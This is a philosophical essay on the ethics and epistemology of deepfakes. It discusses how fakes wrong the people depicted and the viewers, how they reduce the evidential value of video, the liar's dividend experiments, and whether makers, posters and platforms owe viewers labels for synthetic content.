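It is widely accepted that deepfakes can harm both viewers and the people depicted. Cavedon-Taylor, for instance, counts among those harmed the people a fake shows and the viewers it helps to intimidate or blackmail. Some philosophers have tried to cover both groups in a single framework that gives each person four roles in the exchange of information. As individuals, we are knowers when we find things out, and we are known when others find things out about us. Collectively, we are knowers when we maintain the standards by which our society investigates things, and we are known when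 polls and market research describe our population.

These philosophers describe the individual roles in terms of epistemic rights, which determine who is entitled to what information. For example, a patient may ask for the result of her medical test, and the clinic must tell her and must not misinform her. She can also choose not to know, and nobody else may look at the result unless she allows it. She therefore has rights over the same fact both as a knower and as a person known. *Santa, socials, and secrets* (2025) tests Lani Watson's argument in *The Right to Know* that all human beings have epistemic rights against hard cases, including personal relationships. The subtitle of *Deepfakes and Epistemic Rights* (2026), *Violations to the Knower and the Known*, pairs the same two positions.

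Under this framework, a person depicted in a deepfake is wronged as someone known when falsehoods about her spread, and sometimes when nobody believes them. In April 2018 someone put the face of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub onto a performer in a pornographic video, and the video went viral. Most people could tell that the woman was not Ayyub, but the video still undermined her standing as a journalist. The collective role matters too, because the makers of sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly choose women. Benn cites a 2019 survey by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces.

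A deepfake can wrong viewers even if they had no right to the information it falsifies. The framework's proponents say that a deepfake wrongs inquirers who did have such a right, as a patient has a right to her test result. But people scrolling through TikTok have no right to be told what is happening in Paris. If they can complain only about information they were entitled to, the coup video made by a teenager in Burkina Faso wronged almost none of them. A clinic, however, has a duty to inform the patient and a separate duty not to misinform her, and the second can exist without the first. The teenager had no duty to give his viewers news, but he did have a duty not to invent any. The argument from deception supports this duty without assuming that viewers had a prior claim to the facts.

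### Six cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on cases that affect viewers and the people depicted differently. In the table's cases, whoever posts the disaster footage or the confession presents it as genuine, and viewers notice the labels.

| Case | Do viewers have a complaint? | Does a depicted person have one? | What explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented disaster footage with no real person in it | Yes | There is no depicted person | The argument from deception |
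| An actor's consented replica in an undisclosed advertisement | Yes, if it misleads them about something they rely on | No | Deception for viewers; consent, as in Kirkpatrick and Benn, for the actor |
| A sexual deepfake clearly labelled as fake | No | Yes | de Ruiter, Kirkpatrick and Benn |
| A politician's fabricated confession | Yes | Yes | Deception for viewers; all three depicted-person accounts for the politician |
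| Labelled satire | No | Disputed | Kirkpatrick permits caricature but not simulation |
| An unlabelled but accurate reconstruction | Yes, usually a smaller one | Disputed, if it simulates a real person | Deception about the source; Kirkpatrick for the person |

The fake picture of the Lancaster railway bridge belongs in the first row. Accounts centred on the depicted person do not apply to it. Even Benn's material connection would at most link the picture to people whose photographs trained the generator, and she requires consent only for particular uses, such as pornography and advertising, not for showing a broken bridge. Network Rail's complaint is that of a viewer, because it acted on what the picture seemed to show. *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* notes that the EU's AI Act defines deep fakes to include convincing fakes of existing objects, places and events, as well as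 of people.

Suppose an actor licenses his face and voice to a skincare company, which generates a film of him saying he has used its cream for years. The company does not wrong him if it stays within what he agreed to, but viewers have not agreed to anything. They expect advertisements to have scripts and make-up, and few would mind learning that he never went to the studio. But if they think the skin on the screen is his, or that he is describing his own experience, the film has misled them about the cream. How serious their complaint is depends on what they were relying on.

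Flattery and Miller thought that the malaria appeal misrepresented which languages David Beckham could speak. De Ruiter thinks the appeal is easy to recognise as a deepfake, because Beckham appears to speak the other languages in other people's voices. They disagree about what viewers would believe, and Beckham's consent would not settle that. Nor would consent from an actor's heirs. De Ruiter would ask a dead actor's next of kin for permission, and the actor Robin Williams used his will to bar commercial use of his image and voice for 25 years. Heirs can protect the actor's wishes, but they have no authority to accept deception on behalf of the audience.

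A labelled sexual deepfake can wrong the woman it depicts without deceiving its viewers. The label helps her, since fewer people will believe that she took part, but her face is still in the film, and both Kirkpatrick and Benn trace the wrong to that. If someone copies the film without its label, she is worse off, and the new viewers are wronged too because they may be deceived.

The fabricated confession wrongs both the viewers and the person depicted, and each wrong could occur without the other. Suppose the clip shows a politician admitting to a bribe that he really took. Voters now believe something true about the bribe, but they also believe that he confessed, so they think they have better evidence than they do. The politician is wronged too, for the same reason as the man whose cheque B forged. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen 2022) describes a further injury to the person depicted,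 called "illocutionary wronging". He has to publicly deny the confession when he would rather not, and he may have to do so even if most people doubt the clip. If the politician had commissioned the clip himself to pose as the victim of a smear, only the voters would have a complaint.

Labelled satire is the hardest case for the accounts centred on the depicted person. In 2018 BuzzFeed released a video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. Nobody who watches to the end should be deceived. But targets of satire usually object to it, and the right de Ruiter proposes seems to cover any lifelike depiction they would object to. Kirkpatrick allows a crude cartoon of a politician but not a simulation, however clearly labelled. Benn's remarks on fake political speeches also give the target a reason to complain.

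These verdicts seem too strict, because satire would be little use if its targets could veto it. The philosophers who propose the four roles point out that ridicule can be cruel when aimed at the vulnerable but can also restrain the powerful. A better position is that a politician has some claim over how his face is used, but that criticism of his use of power can outweigh that claim when the audience knows the footage is fake. This position would not excuse a sexual deepfake of the same politician, because it criticises nothing he has done.

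An accurate reconstruction can still deceive viewers. Suppose a broadcaster generates lifelike footage of a protest from witnesses' accounts, gets every detail right and adds no label. Viewers learn what happened at the protest, but they also come to believe, falsely, that a camera was there. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, help explain why this matters with the case of a hacker who adds fake tumours to a hospital scan of a patient who happens to have cancer. The radiologist's diagnosis is correct only by luck, so she does not know that the patient is ill. The broadcaster's viewers are better placed, since the footage rests on real testimony, but they take it for independent confirmation when it only repeats what the witnesses said. Any mistake by the witnesses would look as convincing on screen as the rest.

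People who appear in the reconstruction may also have a complaint. For Kirkpatrick, simulating recognisable protesters without their permission wrongs them even if they did everything the footage shows. De Ruiter would instead ask whether the protesters object, and some may be glad of the coverage. Using actors would avoid this problem on Kirkpatrick's account, because actors interpret the people they play. It would also make it much easier for viewers to see that they were watching a reconstruction.

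### Whose permission counts

People can usually waive their own rights, but not other people's. The patient in the medical example can let her sister see the test result, but her neighbour cannot give that permission. The actor's contract with the skincare company likewise settles what the company may do with his face, but not what it may lead customers to believe. A viewer who reads "this is fake" and watches anyway has accepted an invented scene for himself, but he cannot accept it on behalf of the woman in it.

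Neither complaint fully explains the other. If a deepfake wronged the person it shows only by making others believe falsehoods about her, a woman would be mistaken to object to a clearly labelled sexual deepfake of herself. Nor does deceiving viewers matter only when it damages someone's reputation, since the engineers deceived into stopping trains at the Lancaster bridge would then have had nothing to complain of.

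A platform that requires only the depicted person's consent will allow a synthetic advertisement that person agreed to, even if viewers aren't told it is synthetic. If it requires only a label, it will allow a labelled sexual deepfake made without consent. Laws differ in the same way, with some focusing on the depicted person and others on the audience.

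## What viewers lose even when they are not fooled

Under the argument from deception, a viewer has a complaint only if she comes to believe something false, and many viewers never do. A woman in Lyon might see the coup video, guess that it is fake and scroll past. If a stranger's genuine phone footage of police charging a crowd appears in her feed the next evening, she may be unable to decide whether to believe it. She is then worse off than she would have been before fakes became common, even though none has fooled her.

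### How much a video tells its viewers

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He takes his account of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries the information that an event happened if the signal is more likely when the event happened than when it did not. To measure how much information a video carries, Skyrms's approach compares the probability of the event before and after the video appears:

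information = log₂ [ P(event given video) ÷ P(event) ]

Bits measure how much information a video carries about an event. A video that doubles the probability a viewer assigns to the event carries one bit, and one that leaves it unchanged carries none.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability that a minister took a bribe at a certain meeting is 0.2. If he took it, a video of it appears with probability 0.9. If he did not, someone produces a convincing fake with probability 0.01. The probability of a real video is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a fake is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Given the video, the probability that he took the bribe is 0.18 ÷ 0.188, or about 0.96. The video therefore provides log₂(0.96 ÷ 0.2), or about 2.26 bits, of information that he took it, while certainty would provide about 2.32 bits.

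Now suppose faking becomes easy and a fake appears with probability 0.3. The probability that he took the bribe is 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43, and the video carries only 1.1 bits of information.

| Probability of a convincing fake if there was no bribe | Probability of a bribe, given the video | Information in the video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.8 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.1 bits |
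| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 bits |

The video may be genuine in every row. But at a rate of 0.3, a viewer who weighs the evidence correctly should think the minister slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, even if she is watching real footage of the bribe. Fallis compares this to the coral snake, whose coloured bands warn predators that it is venomous. Where harmless king snakes with similar bands are common, the bands are a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

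The loss depends on how well the viewer recognises fakes, because only the ones she misses count. Suppose fakes appear at a rate of 0.3, but she catches two out of three and never rejects a genuine video. For her the rate is 0.1, and the video still carries 1.8 bits. Few viewers seem to be that good. In the detection experiments, people were right about 60% of the time and rejected many genuine clips.

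Fakers have much stronger motives on some subjects than others. Many people would want to fake a tape of a president conspiring with foreign spies, but hardly anyone would bother to fake footage of a parked car. Videos therefore probably lose the most information on contested subjects, where people most need it.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what people know about public life comes from testimony, or what others tell them. Recordings help keep testimony honest, a role Rini (2020) calls an "epistemic backstop" in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*.

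Sometimes a recording directly corrects a false account. In 1974, Richard Nixon's aides were telling the public that he was innocent of the Watergate cover-up when he had to hand over a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. In 2018, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he soon had to resign.

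Rini thinks the mere possibility of a recording matters even more, because people who know that a phone or camera may have captured an event have a reason to describe it truthfully. After Donald Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations, and a month later he said he had none. In her view the hint helped Comey, who had presumably chosen his words knowing that tapes might emerge.

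Deepfakes could weaken both effects through what she calls "backstop crises". A damaging recording appears, the person in it says it is fake, experts argue about it on television, and people end up believing the side they already supported. After enough of these episodes, people trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever supplies it. Recordings can no longer settle disputes between witnesses, who then have less reason to be careful. People who never watch the recordings are also worse off, because they too rely on what officials say.

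Rini limits her claim to public events, since few people expect anyone to record their conversations at home. She suspects, but does not show, that people have lied less since recorders became common. But a crisis of roughly this kind has already happened. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had not appeared in public since a stroke, and his opponents said a new video of him was machine-generated. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

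### Believing a genuine video without knowing

A viewer can correctly believe a genuine video and still not know what happened. Philosophers illustrate this with Henry, who is driving through countryside full of fake barns that are only painted fronts. He points to the only real one and calls it a barn. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but he would have said the same about any of the fakes. Many philosophers conclude that he does not know it is a barn because his belief is unsafe, meaning he could easily have formed a false belief in the same way.

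Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, applies this to online video. In his example, the twins Adam and Casey have so far watched only genuine videos on YouTube. Every video the site's algorithm might have shown Adam is also genuine, but it could easily have shown Casey convincing deepfakes. Casey's beliefs are as true as her brother's, and she cannot tell her situation from his. Yet on this view, Adam knows what his videos show and Casey does not.

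This argument may rule out too much knowledge. Matthews tests it on Duncan Pritchard's theory, which says that knowledge requires a true belief that comes from the person's own abilities and could not easily have been false. He changes the example so that the algorithm inserts only one deepfake. Intuitively, Casey still knows what the genuine videos show. But Pritchard's theory seems to imply that she does not, because she could easily have watched the fake. If so, hardly anyone learns anything from online video, and Matthews treats this as a problem for the theory.

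Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, is more pessimistic. He argues that fakes can threaten knowledge if they probably exist in the viewer's environment, even if none actually do. He also describes losses that do not depend on a theory of knowledge. People who are worried about fakes may hesitate to believe true things, or decide that checking would take too long and stop looking. These losses describe the woman in Lyon better than the claim that she has lost all knowledge from video. Fallis's measure can represent how much weaker her evidence has become.

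### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The liar can do this without making a deepfake, because viewers know that deepfakes exist.

In the main experiments of *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), over 15,000 American adults saw reports of real scandals involving four politicians. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed opponents. Against written reports, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, compared with no reply. In the first study, the share of participants who said they would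 not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims also worked better than an apology, and even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

The claims mostly failed against video. The politician gained in only one of four tests, with the version that blamed opponents, in a study conducted just after the 2022 elections. The researchers found this fairly reassuring, since it suggests that viewers trust what they can see. They note, however, that the replies were not quite equivalent, because the politician simply denied the text story but had to claim that the video was a deepfake, which may be harder to believe. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes also fell, from 22% in the first study, in early 2021, to 8% in late 2022.

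A newer experiment, *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024, 182 people, mostly German students, were shown genuine clips of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, and then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The deepfake claim also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

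This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because Schiff and colleagues compared deepfake claims about video with silence, not with an apology. An apology admits the offence, so part of the gap may reflect the damage done by apologising rather than the benefit of lying. The mediation analysis fits this reading, since belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Grohmann and colleagues offer a different explanation for the earlier failures. About half of the videos in those experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe things they have seen before.

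The evidence for a dividend is therefore strong for written reports but mixed for video. Both studies predate Sora 2 and Veo 3, so viewers may now be readier to accept the excuse. Neither study found that a single false claim lowered trust in the media generally, although that trust was already low among the Americans, at between 23% and 33%. Repeated claims might lower it. Schiff and colleagues also suspect that politicians who truthfully call a fake a fake may gain little from doing so.

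### Why the loss may be smaller than it looks

People have faked photographs for as long as cameras have been widely available. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched in print for photographs of fairies, and Soviet censors removed Stalin's companions from a group photograph until he stood alone. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) uses the history of manipulated images to argue that deepfakes are less new than many people claim. People have continued to learn from photographs despite the fakes, which he attributes to the social rules for making and publishing photographs.

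Habgood-Coote's explanation challenges Rini's contrast between recordings, which let us see for ourselves, and testimony, which makes us rely on someone else. He compares recordings to instruments such as thermometers. We can read a thermometer without trusting a particular person, but we rely on people to design and maintain it properly. Similarly, a viewer relies on a whole practice of recording, editing and publishing. Newspaper photographs remained credible after Photoshop arrived because photojournalists who alter them are punished. Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes make beliefs based on video less secure, but he calls the loss Fallis identifies merely quantitative and thinks the answer lies more in enforcing good practice than in technology.

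Rini considers the comparison with Photoshop and replies that moving pictures with sound grip people more than still photographs do, so doubts about them may be more unsettling. She adds that machine learning makes it easier for fakers to answer sceptics. A second recording of the same event is normally strong support for a doubted one, but a faker may be able to generate that as well.

Social rules protect viewers best where someone enforces them. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer, but the teenager who made the coup video had no editor, and Facebook said he had broken none of its rules. Habgood-Coote's account can explain this case, because it implies that video from a badly regulated platform deserves less trust. But that does little to help people who get most of their news there.

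Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the threat is serious. They start from animal signals, which often survive in spite of mimics, and identify four mechanisms that keep signals reliable:

- **Common interest.** Hungry chicks beg honestly because they and their parents both want them to survive. Similarly, people who share family photographs or sell goods online usually want accurate pictures, as do the people who look at them.
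- **Physical limits.** Some spiders judge a rival's weight from the vibrations of the web, which a light spider cannot easily fake. An automatic camera similarly limits how far its user can alter a scene.
- **Cost.** A peacock needs to be healthy to grow a large tail, and a convincing fake used to take far more work than a snapshot.
- **Punishment.** Rhesus monkeys harass others that find food without calling, and newspapers penalise photographers who manipulate pictures.

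The difficulty of making deepfakes protected viewers much better in 2022 than it does now. At that time, according to the paper, a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and many recordings of the person. The paper also warned that photography might stop working as a signal if fakes became as easy to make as honest pictures. That has now happened for many scenes. Common interest has also weakened where platforms pay for views, because people can earn money from videos that viewers would not have wanted if they had known they were fake.

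It is hard to say how common fakes have become. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking organisation checks. Fact-checkers look for suspicious material, so this figure doesn't measure the share of false content online. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, though that figure would depend heavily on what he counts as fake.

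Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that trusting a signal can be worthwhile even if most instances are false, provided that mistakes do little harm. If most fakes were funny videos of cats, people would lose little by believing them. In the example of the minister, with fakes at a rate of 0.3, the odds are four to three that the video is fake. Acting on it is still worthwhile if ignoring a genuine video would do more than four-thirds as much harm as acting on a fake one. The difference in harm was much larger at the Lancaster bridge, where ignoring real damage could have killed people. Network Rail was right to stop the trains, but its passengers were still delayed. The argument gives people a reason to keep paying attention to videos, but fakes can still leave them worse off.

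The two philosophers also argue that fakes cannot destroy trust in recordings because they depend on that trust to work, just as mimicry would stop protecting mimics if they became so common that predators ignored the warning colours. Cavedon-Taylor replies that the same could have been said of trolling, which relies on other people writing in earnest. Yet trolling became a normal part of life online and developed more harmful forms. Even if fakes do settle at a stable level, that level need not be good for viewers, because it depends only on when makers stop benefiting from another fake.

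Disbelief does not fully protect viewers either. Harris has argued that a fake can link a person with an act in viewers' minds even if they do not believe it happened. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 participants, gives this some support. A deepfake of a politician caused misperceptions and worsened participants' opinions of the politician, despite its low credibility. But some participants must have formed false beliefs, so the experiment does not isolate people who rejected the video completely.

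In 2021, Harris was more optimistic about news. According to Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the debate, he conceded that deepfakes may threaten the value of "bare" footage, but argued that footage from an appropriate source remains good evidence. On this view, news organisations have to work harder to check what they broadcast, while viewers still have to consider where a video comes from, as they always should have. Habgood-Coote points out that by Rini's standards this reply concedes the main point, because a recording that needs a trusted source behind it has become a kind of testimony.

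If viewers believe only footage from established organisations, the loss also falls on people without a trusted name. Phone pictures taken by ordinary people were essential to reporting on the 2011 tsunami in Japan and the Arab Spring uprisings. A bystander who films police charging a crowd in Lyon would first have to persuade an established organisation to vouch for the footage, and viewers would lose any footage that no organisation had the time or wish to check.

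In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Cavedon-Taylor (2025) finds no evidence that deepfakes have swung an election. He cites an analysis of attempts in ten countries in 2023, which found little effect on the results. He thinks the fakes were already good enough to mislead voters, but that voters expect spin and lies and so doubt most political claims. He calls this a catch-22, since reforms that made politicians more honest would probably make voters more trusting, and deepfakes could then do more damage. He offers this as a possibility rather than a prediction. His evidence stops in 2024, and election results could stay the same even if viewers lost a lot of information, because voters who no longer expect to learn anything from a video will not change their vote after watching one.

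### Who is wronged, and by whom

A viewer can lose information without being wronged. King snakes that look like coral snakes make the coral snake's colours less informative to predators, but they don't wrong the predators. The woman in Lyon has a complaint only if someone owed her better evidence, or at least had a duty to her not to spoil the evidence she had.

A viewer who is not fooled cannot rely on the argument from deception, because nobody has given her a false belief. Habgood-Coote's account suggests another basis for complaint. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, who holds that people who rely on an instrument have a right to expect those who make, operate and maintain it to follow the rules of the practice. If the same is true of recordings, every viewer who relies on them has a complaint against people who pass off fakes, even fakes she never sees. Similarly, the main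 victim of a forged banknote is the shopkeeper who accepts it, but people with genuine notes are also worse off when shops start refusing notes. Each viewer's complaint is small, but a great many viewers have one.

The public as a whole bears part of the loss. Officials are more careful about what they tell everyone when they might be recorded, and the public holds that benefit in common. Philosophers who describe people as collective knowers can account for this kind of loss, because a society's standards of evidence belong to all its members together. A viewer who enjoys being fooled cannot consent to that loss for everyone else.

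Viewers may sometimes lose confidence in real footage when nobody is to blame. If someone copies a studio's clearly labelled film clip without its label, the studio has added to the supply of convincing fakes without deceiving anyone. Journalists who report accurately on deepfakes make their audiences more suspicious, and warnings can lower trust in genuine videos too. Viewers have no good complaint against the studio or the journalists.

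One maker usually adds little to the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that convincing fakes exist for 300 out of every 1,000 bribes that never happened. One more fake lowers the probability that a video shows a real bribe by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If there were only 10 fakes, an eleventh would lower it by about 0.4 points, five times as much. If makers were responsible only for the damage they add, each would be responsible for less as fakes became more common, and the last to join in could argue that the evidence was already ruined.

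Kant's test avoids this problem because it depends on what would happen if everyone did the same. A fake meant to convince therefore fails the test however little damage it adds. Carl Öhman takes a similar approach to private sexual deepfakes. As Cavedon-Taylor explains, Öhman accepts that a single one may look harmless, but condemns it as part of a phenomenon that sustains gender inequality.

The maker of the coup video therefore has a serious responsibility to the viewers he deceived and a slight one to the woman in Lyon. Politicians who call a genuine recording a deepfake, by contrast, lie to their audience about a particular piece of evidence, so everyone they persuade has an ordinary complaint against them, however many other people tell the same lie.

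None of these people has much control over how many fakes viewers encounter. That depends mostly on how easily people can make fakes with the available tools, whether platforms pay for them, and whether viewers can find out which items are synthetic.

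## Whether viewers are owed disclosure, and by whom

The teenager who made the coup video had a duty not to deceive his viewers, but he could have met it without a label by drawing the scene as a cartoon or keeping the video to himself. The argument from deception therefore gives viewers only a conditional claim to disclosure. Anyone who posts a lifelike synthetic scene where people expect recordings must tell them it is synthetic. The philosopher Sarah Fisher defends a broader duty to label synthetic content generally, with social media platforms enforcing it.

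### Fisher's case for labels

Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, counts anything that generative AI produces as synthetic, including text. Her main claim is that people need to be able to identify synthetic content in order to believe truths and reject falsehoods as reliably as they can.

Fisher begins with accuracy. A generator works from patterns in earlier data, and much of its appeal is that it can make unreal things look real. Someone could use it to reconstruct a historical event from good sources, but she expects people to keep using image, video and sound generators mainly to show things that never happened. She thinks the point is weaker for text, because companies that build language models into search or customer service have good reason to make the answers true.

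False synthetic items are also unusually convincing. Drawings can be inaccurate, but nobody mistakes them for records, while photographs look real and are usually roughly accurate. Synthetic images can look as real as photographs and be as inaccurate as drawings, a combination Fisher calls "realistic fantasy". Viewers who protected themselves by doubting everything would reject genuine footage too, whereas labels would let them focus their doubts on the riskiest items. Fisher accepts that this reasoning also applies to skilfully doctored photographs, but leaves open whether they need labels, since they take more effort to make and may do too little harm to justify a rule.

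Her third point is that synthetic text calls for different checks. People judge each other's claims by asking what the speaker knows and wants, but looking for a motive will not expose a language model's mistakes. Fisher gives the example of invented citations. A model can rarely work out an article's title and publisher from word probabilities, so it may cite a plausible article that does not exist. Readers who know that a model wrote the text can check the references, but few know which errors to expect, and Fisher is only cautiously optimistic that they will learn. This part of her case is the most likely to weaken as technology improves, because models that look up their sources should invent fewer of them, whereas better video generators make fabricated footage more convincing.

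Fisher also argues that, accuracy aside, audiences have an interest in knowing whether a person is expressing themselves. If AI turned out to have written Jane Austen's *Emma*, readers would probably admire it less. She considers this a weak reason for labels, because admiring a work in the wrong way does little harm and few posts are art. Her stronger example is political opinion. If bots were behind a wave of posts calling for proportional representation in Britain, readers could reasonably discount the posts, because bots have no say in the matter.

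She does not extend this to people who adopt a machine's words as their own. In her view, text that someone pastes from ChatGPT into a post becomes part of that person's expression and needs no label. This exemption may be too broad. In the case of the AI-written eulogy discussed by Sahebi and Montefiore, for example, mourners may care who wrote the words even if the speaker endorses them.

Fisher's reasons show that labels would be useful to audiences, but not that anyone owes them one. Viewers would also benefit from knowing who paid for a post, but few people think they are always entitled to know. For lifelike scenes, the argument from deception gives posters a duty to disclose, because a poster who says nothing lets viewers believe that a camera was there. The case for a duty to label machine-written opinions and art is weaker because it depends only on the interests Fisher identifies.

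### Limiting labels to plausible content

If labels exist to prevent mistakes, synthetic media that nobody could mistake for a recording does not need them. Fisher accepts this limit. An image of a lettuce with the face of Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, or a video of a cat sprouting wings would not need a label. An image of Truss wearing a lettuce suit or a video of someone abusing a cat would need one, because both are plausible.

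However, Fisher suspects that nobody could apply this limit in practice, and she would rather label all synthetic content than none. She does not explain why, but one difficulty is that moderators would have to decide, item by item, what a reasonable audience could take for real, and audiences differ. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), voluntary guidance from a non-profit whose members include technology companies, media organisations and civil society groups, recognises that the threshold for realism may vary with media literacy and region.

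Some platforms apply a similar limit anyway. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that YouTube exempts unrealistic imagery and minor cosmetic edits from disclosure, but that only 9 of 40 platforms explicitly define AI-generated content or related concepts. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about two-thirds of 40 popular platforms had rules that specifically addressed such content in spring 2025.

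The difficulty mostly affects enforcement. A person who has made a clip of a collapsed bridge knows it could pass for real, so she can apply the limit to her own work even if a moderator with thousands of clips to review cannot.

Labelling everything would also have drawbacks. Fisher worries that labels could spoil jokes, and Facebook tried "satire" labels in 2014 without success. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) reports that the voice-cloning company Respeecher fears that labelling a character's voice could distract audiences from the story. Adobe expects minor AI edits to become so common that viewers will learn little from either a label or its absence.

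### Objections to a legal requirement

Chomanski and Lauwaert argue in *Automated Propaganda* (2025) that the law should not require labels on political content that AI generates or bots spread. They think such labels are unlikely to improve political discussion, because people reason very poorly about politically relevant information, including whether a bot or a language model produced a message. They also argue that the threat of coordinated disinformation campaigns, the main motivation for these laws, appears overstated.

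Fisher's argument depends on labels helping people form accurate beliefs, so people's poor reasoning is a serious problem for it. She accepts that research on how users respond will help decide whether labels remain justified. Some evidence supports the objection. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from an expert AI model, labeled as coming from a human policy expert, or not labeled at all.

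The objection does not defeat the argument from deception. Doug's viewers have a complaint about the fake clip of Ethel even if they would have reasoned badly about the truth, just as a clinic may not invent a patient's test result because she might misread the real one. The objection is also weaker for recordings than for arguments. Learning that a chatbot wrote a case for lower taxes does not make the case any better or worse. But once viewers learn that nobody filmed Ethel laughing with Frank, the clip gives them no reason to think that she laughed with him, although some of her opponents may refuse to accept this.

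If the threat of disinformation campaigns is overstated, a law may not be justified. But an individual who deceives people still wrongs them, as the teenager behind the coup video did.

*Regulating Bot Speech* argues that requiring bots to identify themselves poses a problem specific to American law, because the requirement fits poorly with the government's stated goals and enforcing it could expose anonymous speakers. People can still meet the moral duty to disclose without giving their names, by writing "made with AI" above a clip.

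### Rules that ignore how an item was made

Fisher also co-wrote a paper that seems to point the other way. In *Moderating Synthetic Content*, Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue that platforms should enforce their existing rules on harmful content regardless of the technology behind it. Their example is a post claiming that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. Readers who do not know its source are equally likely to be misled whether a chatbot or the user wrote it. Rules written for AI can also leave gaps. Meta's former policy on manipulated media covered AI-altered videos of people saying things they had not said, but not fake videos of people doing things they had not done.

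In an argument about what platforms should remove or restrict, Fisher and colleagues call labelling commendable because audiences have an interest in knowing the source of what they read and see. A reader of an essay denying human-caused climate change, for example, would want to know whether an oil lobbyist, a climatologist or a chatbot wrote it. But Fisher and colleagues consider labels a very limited solution, since people who mean to deceive will not add them and will choose tools that leave no watermark. Labels also do little about content that promotes hateful stereotypes.

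Even perfect enforcement of existing rules would leave many viewers deceived, because platforms mostly restrict misleading content only when it could cause serious harm. YouTube bans misleading manipulated video where there may be a serious risk of egregious harm. Facebook told Macron that the coup video broke none of its rules. Disclosure can protect viewers in such cases, and can also let platforms leave up speech they would otherwise remove. Fisher and colleagues note that fake audio of a politician may be understood as satire if its creator labels it.

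A technology-neutral approach shows that the moral duty to disclose should not apply only to AI. A picture made in Photoshop that showed the Lancaster bridge broken could have stopped the trains too, and its maker would have owed viewers the same disclosure.

### Dividing the duty

Partnership on AI divides responsibility among builders of the technology, creators of synthetic media, and distributors who publish or carry it. One organisation can have several roles, as when a social media company offers its own video generator. Distributors include newspapers, which mostly publish their own material, and platforms such as TikTok, which mostly carry other people's.

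Hank, who shared the fake video of Ethel because he believed it, does not clearly fit any of these categories. He did not make it and is neither a publisher nor a platform. Considering the maker and the poster separately is clearer, even though they are often the same person.

**The maker** knows how the item came about and so has the strongest duty to disclose. The framework recommends disclosure especially when not knowing about the synthetic elements "changes the way the content is perceived". But makers often have a reason to say nothing. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models viewers who value labelled content at only a fraction *f* of its quality. If the platform detects AI use that the creator did not disclose, they multiply the value by a further factor *k*. Suppose the platform catches a proportion *p* of undisclosed items and the maker's reward depends on how much viewers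 value the content. Saying nothing then pays better than disclosing when:

(1 − p) + p × k × f > f

For example, if *f* is 0.6 and *k* is 0.5, the maker does better by saying nothing unless the platform catches more than 57% of undisclosed items. Platforms may well catch fewer. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and experts examined 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. These incentives do not excuse makers, but they make it unwise to rely on them alone for disclosure.

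**The poster** has the same duty as the maker if she knows the item is synthetic. Hank did not know, so he could not have disclosed it, but he could still leave any existing label in place and tell his followers once he learned the truth. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes bills that would bar anyone from removing a disclosure from AI content. People can obey that rule without knowing how an item was made. If a bot posts the item, the duty falls on whoever set up the account, since a bot cannot have duties.

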